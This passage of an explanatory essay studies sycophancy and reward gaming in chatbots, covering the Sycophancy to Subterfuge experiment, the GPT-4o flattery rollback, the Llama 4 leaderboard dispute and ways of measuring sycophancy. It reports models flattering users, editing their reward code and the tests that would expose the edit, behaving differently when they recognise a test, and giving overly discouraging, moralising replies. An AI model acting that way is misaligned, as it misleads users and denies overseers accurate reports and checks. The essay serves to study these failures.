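Paid raters are harder to target because a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges is evidence that such weaknesses exist.

### From gaming a score to rewriting it

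An AI could also bypass the rater and alter its reward directly. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether training on mild gaming makes this more likely. The researchers trained a model on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with political flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

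The experiment shows that gaming can spread to a more serious form that training never rewarded, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Williams and colleagues point out that the researchers had carefully designed the sequence of tasks and that the behaviour was still very rare. In Williams and colleagues' own chatbots, harmful habits learned in one situation often carried over to others, such as a different kind of conversation. This partly supports the finding that gaming can spread, but none of those situations let a chatbot change its reward directly.

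Denison and colleagues also left the reward code where the model could edit it. Ordinary computer security can prevent such edits, but it can't remove a chatbot's opportunity to manipulate the users whose ratings train it, because the chatbot has to be able to talk to them.

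## What happened when deployed chatbots were tuned to user approval

Williams and colleagues used simulated users who rewarded their chatbots for harmful agreement. In April 2025, a milder form of the problem appeared with real users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering. The same month, a dispute broke out over Chatbot Arena, where developers had begun to compete for public votes.

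### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting people, the withdrawn model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

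OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and decides how much each counts. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

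A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a frank one, while users' ratings give it 2 points more. The starting policy flatters 20% of the time, and λ is 5:

| Weight on users' ratings | Combined reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 3% |
| 30% | −0.1 | 13% |
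| 40% | +0.2 | 40% |

If a tenth of the weight moves to users' ratings, the model still flatters less than it did before training. If another tenth moves, it flatters twice as often as it did before training, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights it used.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and patterns of use. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it.

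But the training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the test measured much the same thing with the same kind of rater. Testing on new users can show that a model has only learned the quirks of earlier users' ratings, but it can't expose a weakness that both groups share. If flattery wins 56% of votes in the training data, it should win about 56% in the test, and the company will record the extra flattery as an improvement.

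Users also gave their ratings early. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment were similarly satisfied until they found out what they had bought.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers gave a warning. They judge new models partly against the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and not just on whether they enjoy the conversation. Some felt the model was slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style, and they didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong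 call".

The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was overruling those testers. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because testers probably have vague misgivings about many harmless updates too. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B test results are good.

The episode is strong evidence about the tests, since OpenAI reported both their good results and the withdrawal a few days later, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an "early assessment", and reported no comparison between versions trained with and without the new reward. It also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

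It is also unclear whether the thumbs ratings were new. The first account describes them as a signal OpenAI already used to train its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward introduced in this update. So we can't say how much of the flattery came from users' ratings, or whether giving them less weight would have been harmless.

### Chatbot Arena as a target

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, run by the organisation LMArena, enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous answers. These votes determine how models rank, and a high rank brings a company publicity, which gives it a reason to tune its models to voters' preferences.

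In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users then found the public release much less expressive and missed the emojis. In the more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons that LMArena published, the leaderboard version gave longer and more engaging answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised models. LMArena then changed its policy.

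Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Testing many versions and publishing the highest-scoring one is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the public's votes as the reward. The winner may score highest because it was lucky with its voters, which is the optimiser's curse, or because it suits the voters' tastes better than the other versions.

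To measure how much luck affects a model's score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributed the first gap to ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. On the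 Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning 51.6%.

Luck alone probably adds far less than 100 points. If a company entered 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of 21 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena is also right that new votes remove this error.

New votes don't remove the effect of voters' tastes, though. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This is true to the extent that voters are good judges. If they overrate warmth or length, a version chosen for either will keep its high score however many people vote, just as new users didn't reveal the problem with GPT-4o.

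Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers can train for the leaderboard. When they fine-tuned models on different data mixtures, increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little, which suggests that the models were learning to suit the Arena rather than becoming generally better. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't establish that the models would have climbed the live leaderboard.

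LMArena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had come in. The label addresses the risk that the chosen version scored well by luck. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule, under which LMArena would publish every score, including those of private versions, and companies could test perhaps three versions at a time. Their rule would also limit how far a company could select for the voters' tastes.

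### Correcting for style

Operators can also try to remove the effect of style from the scores. Since 2024 LMArena has published rankings that treat length and formatting as separate influences on each vote. In simplified form, this adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = σ(score of a − score of b + w × difference in length)

The fit estimates w and the scores together from the votes. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, a score gap of 0.41, of which the fit attributes 0.30 to its longer answers. The corrected gap is 0.11, so the model would win an expected 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

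Correcting for answer length can change which model ranks first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts for length on HealthBench, a test of health advice that tends to reward longer answers. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9, but its answers were about 30% longer. After the adjustment, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5.

The operators can correct only for features they have thought to measure, and unearned praise is harder to measure than length. The correction can also be unfair to a model whose longer answers contain more of what people need.

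### Measuring sycophancy directly

An A/B test can be useful if it measures the behaviour itself instead of users' approval. Early tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, measured how often the model was sycophantic. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in conversations with free users and 75% less common with paying users, according to preliminary figures listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

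Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall rate alone would have obscured the higher rate in conversations about relationships, where Cheng and colleagues found that an approving chatbot made people less willing to apologise. The figures depend on how the classifier measures deserved praise, which is hard to define when the subject is someone's faith.

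Before a release, developers have to rely on simulated conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. One AI plays the user in scenarios from a largely handwritten list, and another scores the replies on several dozen qualities. The judge was an earlier Claude model, so it could share blind spots with the model it was scoring. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios it chose. It also acknowledges that most sessions are in English and that very long conversations get limited coverage.

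OpenAI simulates long conversations to test for emotional reliance, where a user becomes too dependent on the chatbot. The simulated user reacts to each reply, and the test checks every chatbot message instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models increasingly notice such tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticises Anthropic for saying little about which way the behaviour changed, or by how much. If a model were franker when it recognised a test, it would look less sycophantic than it is, so rates from real conversations are more valuable.

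A low sycophancy score can also become a target. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed this increase.

### What users notice that paid raters miss

Even so, users' feedback has some value. Anthropic still pays workers to choose between answers, but these workers rarely know what a real user needed or what happened next. Users often find out that the code didn't run or that the restaurant had closed. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

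Users also bring chatbots problems that developers didn't plan for. One of OpenAI's main lessons from April 2025 was that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Feedback after the release also helped OpenAI recognise within two days that the update had failed. Unlike a thumbs-up, which records only that a user was pleased, a complaint can explain what is wrong.

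One safer use of feedback is to choose what to check, rather than to decide what counts as good. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often the new model made any error in the same situations, and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. A model can't pass this test by being agreeable, because the test measures factual accuracy, not user satisfaction.

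A test built from users' complaints will contain few cases of successful flattery, because users have little reason to complain when a chatbot wrongly tells them that their business plan is brilliant.
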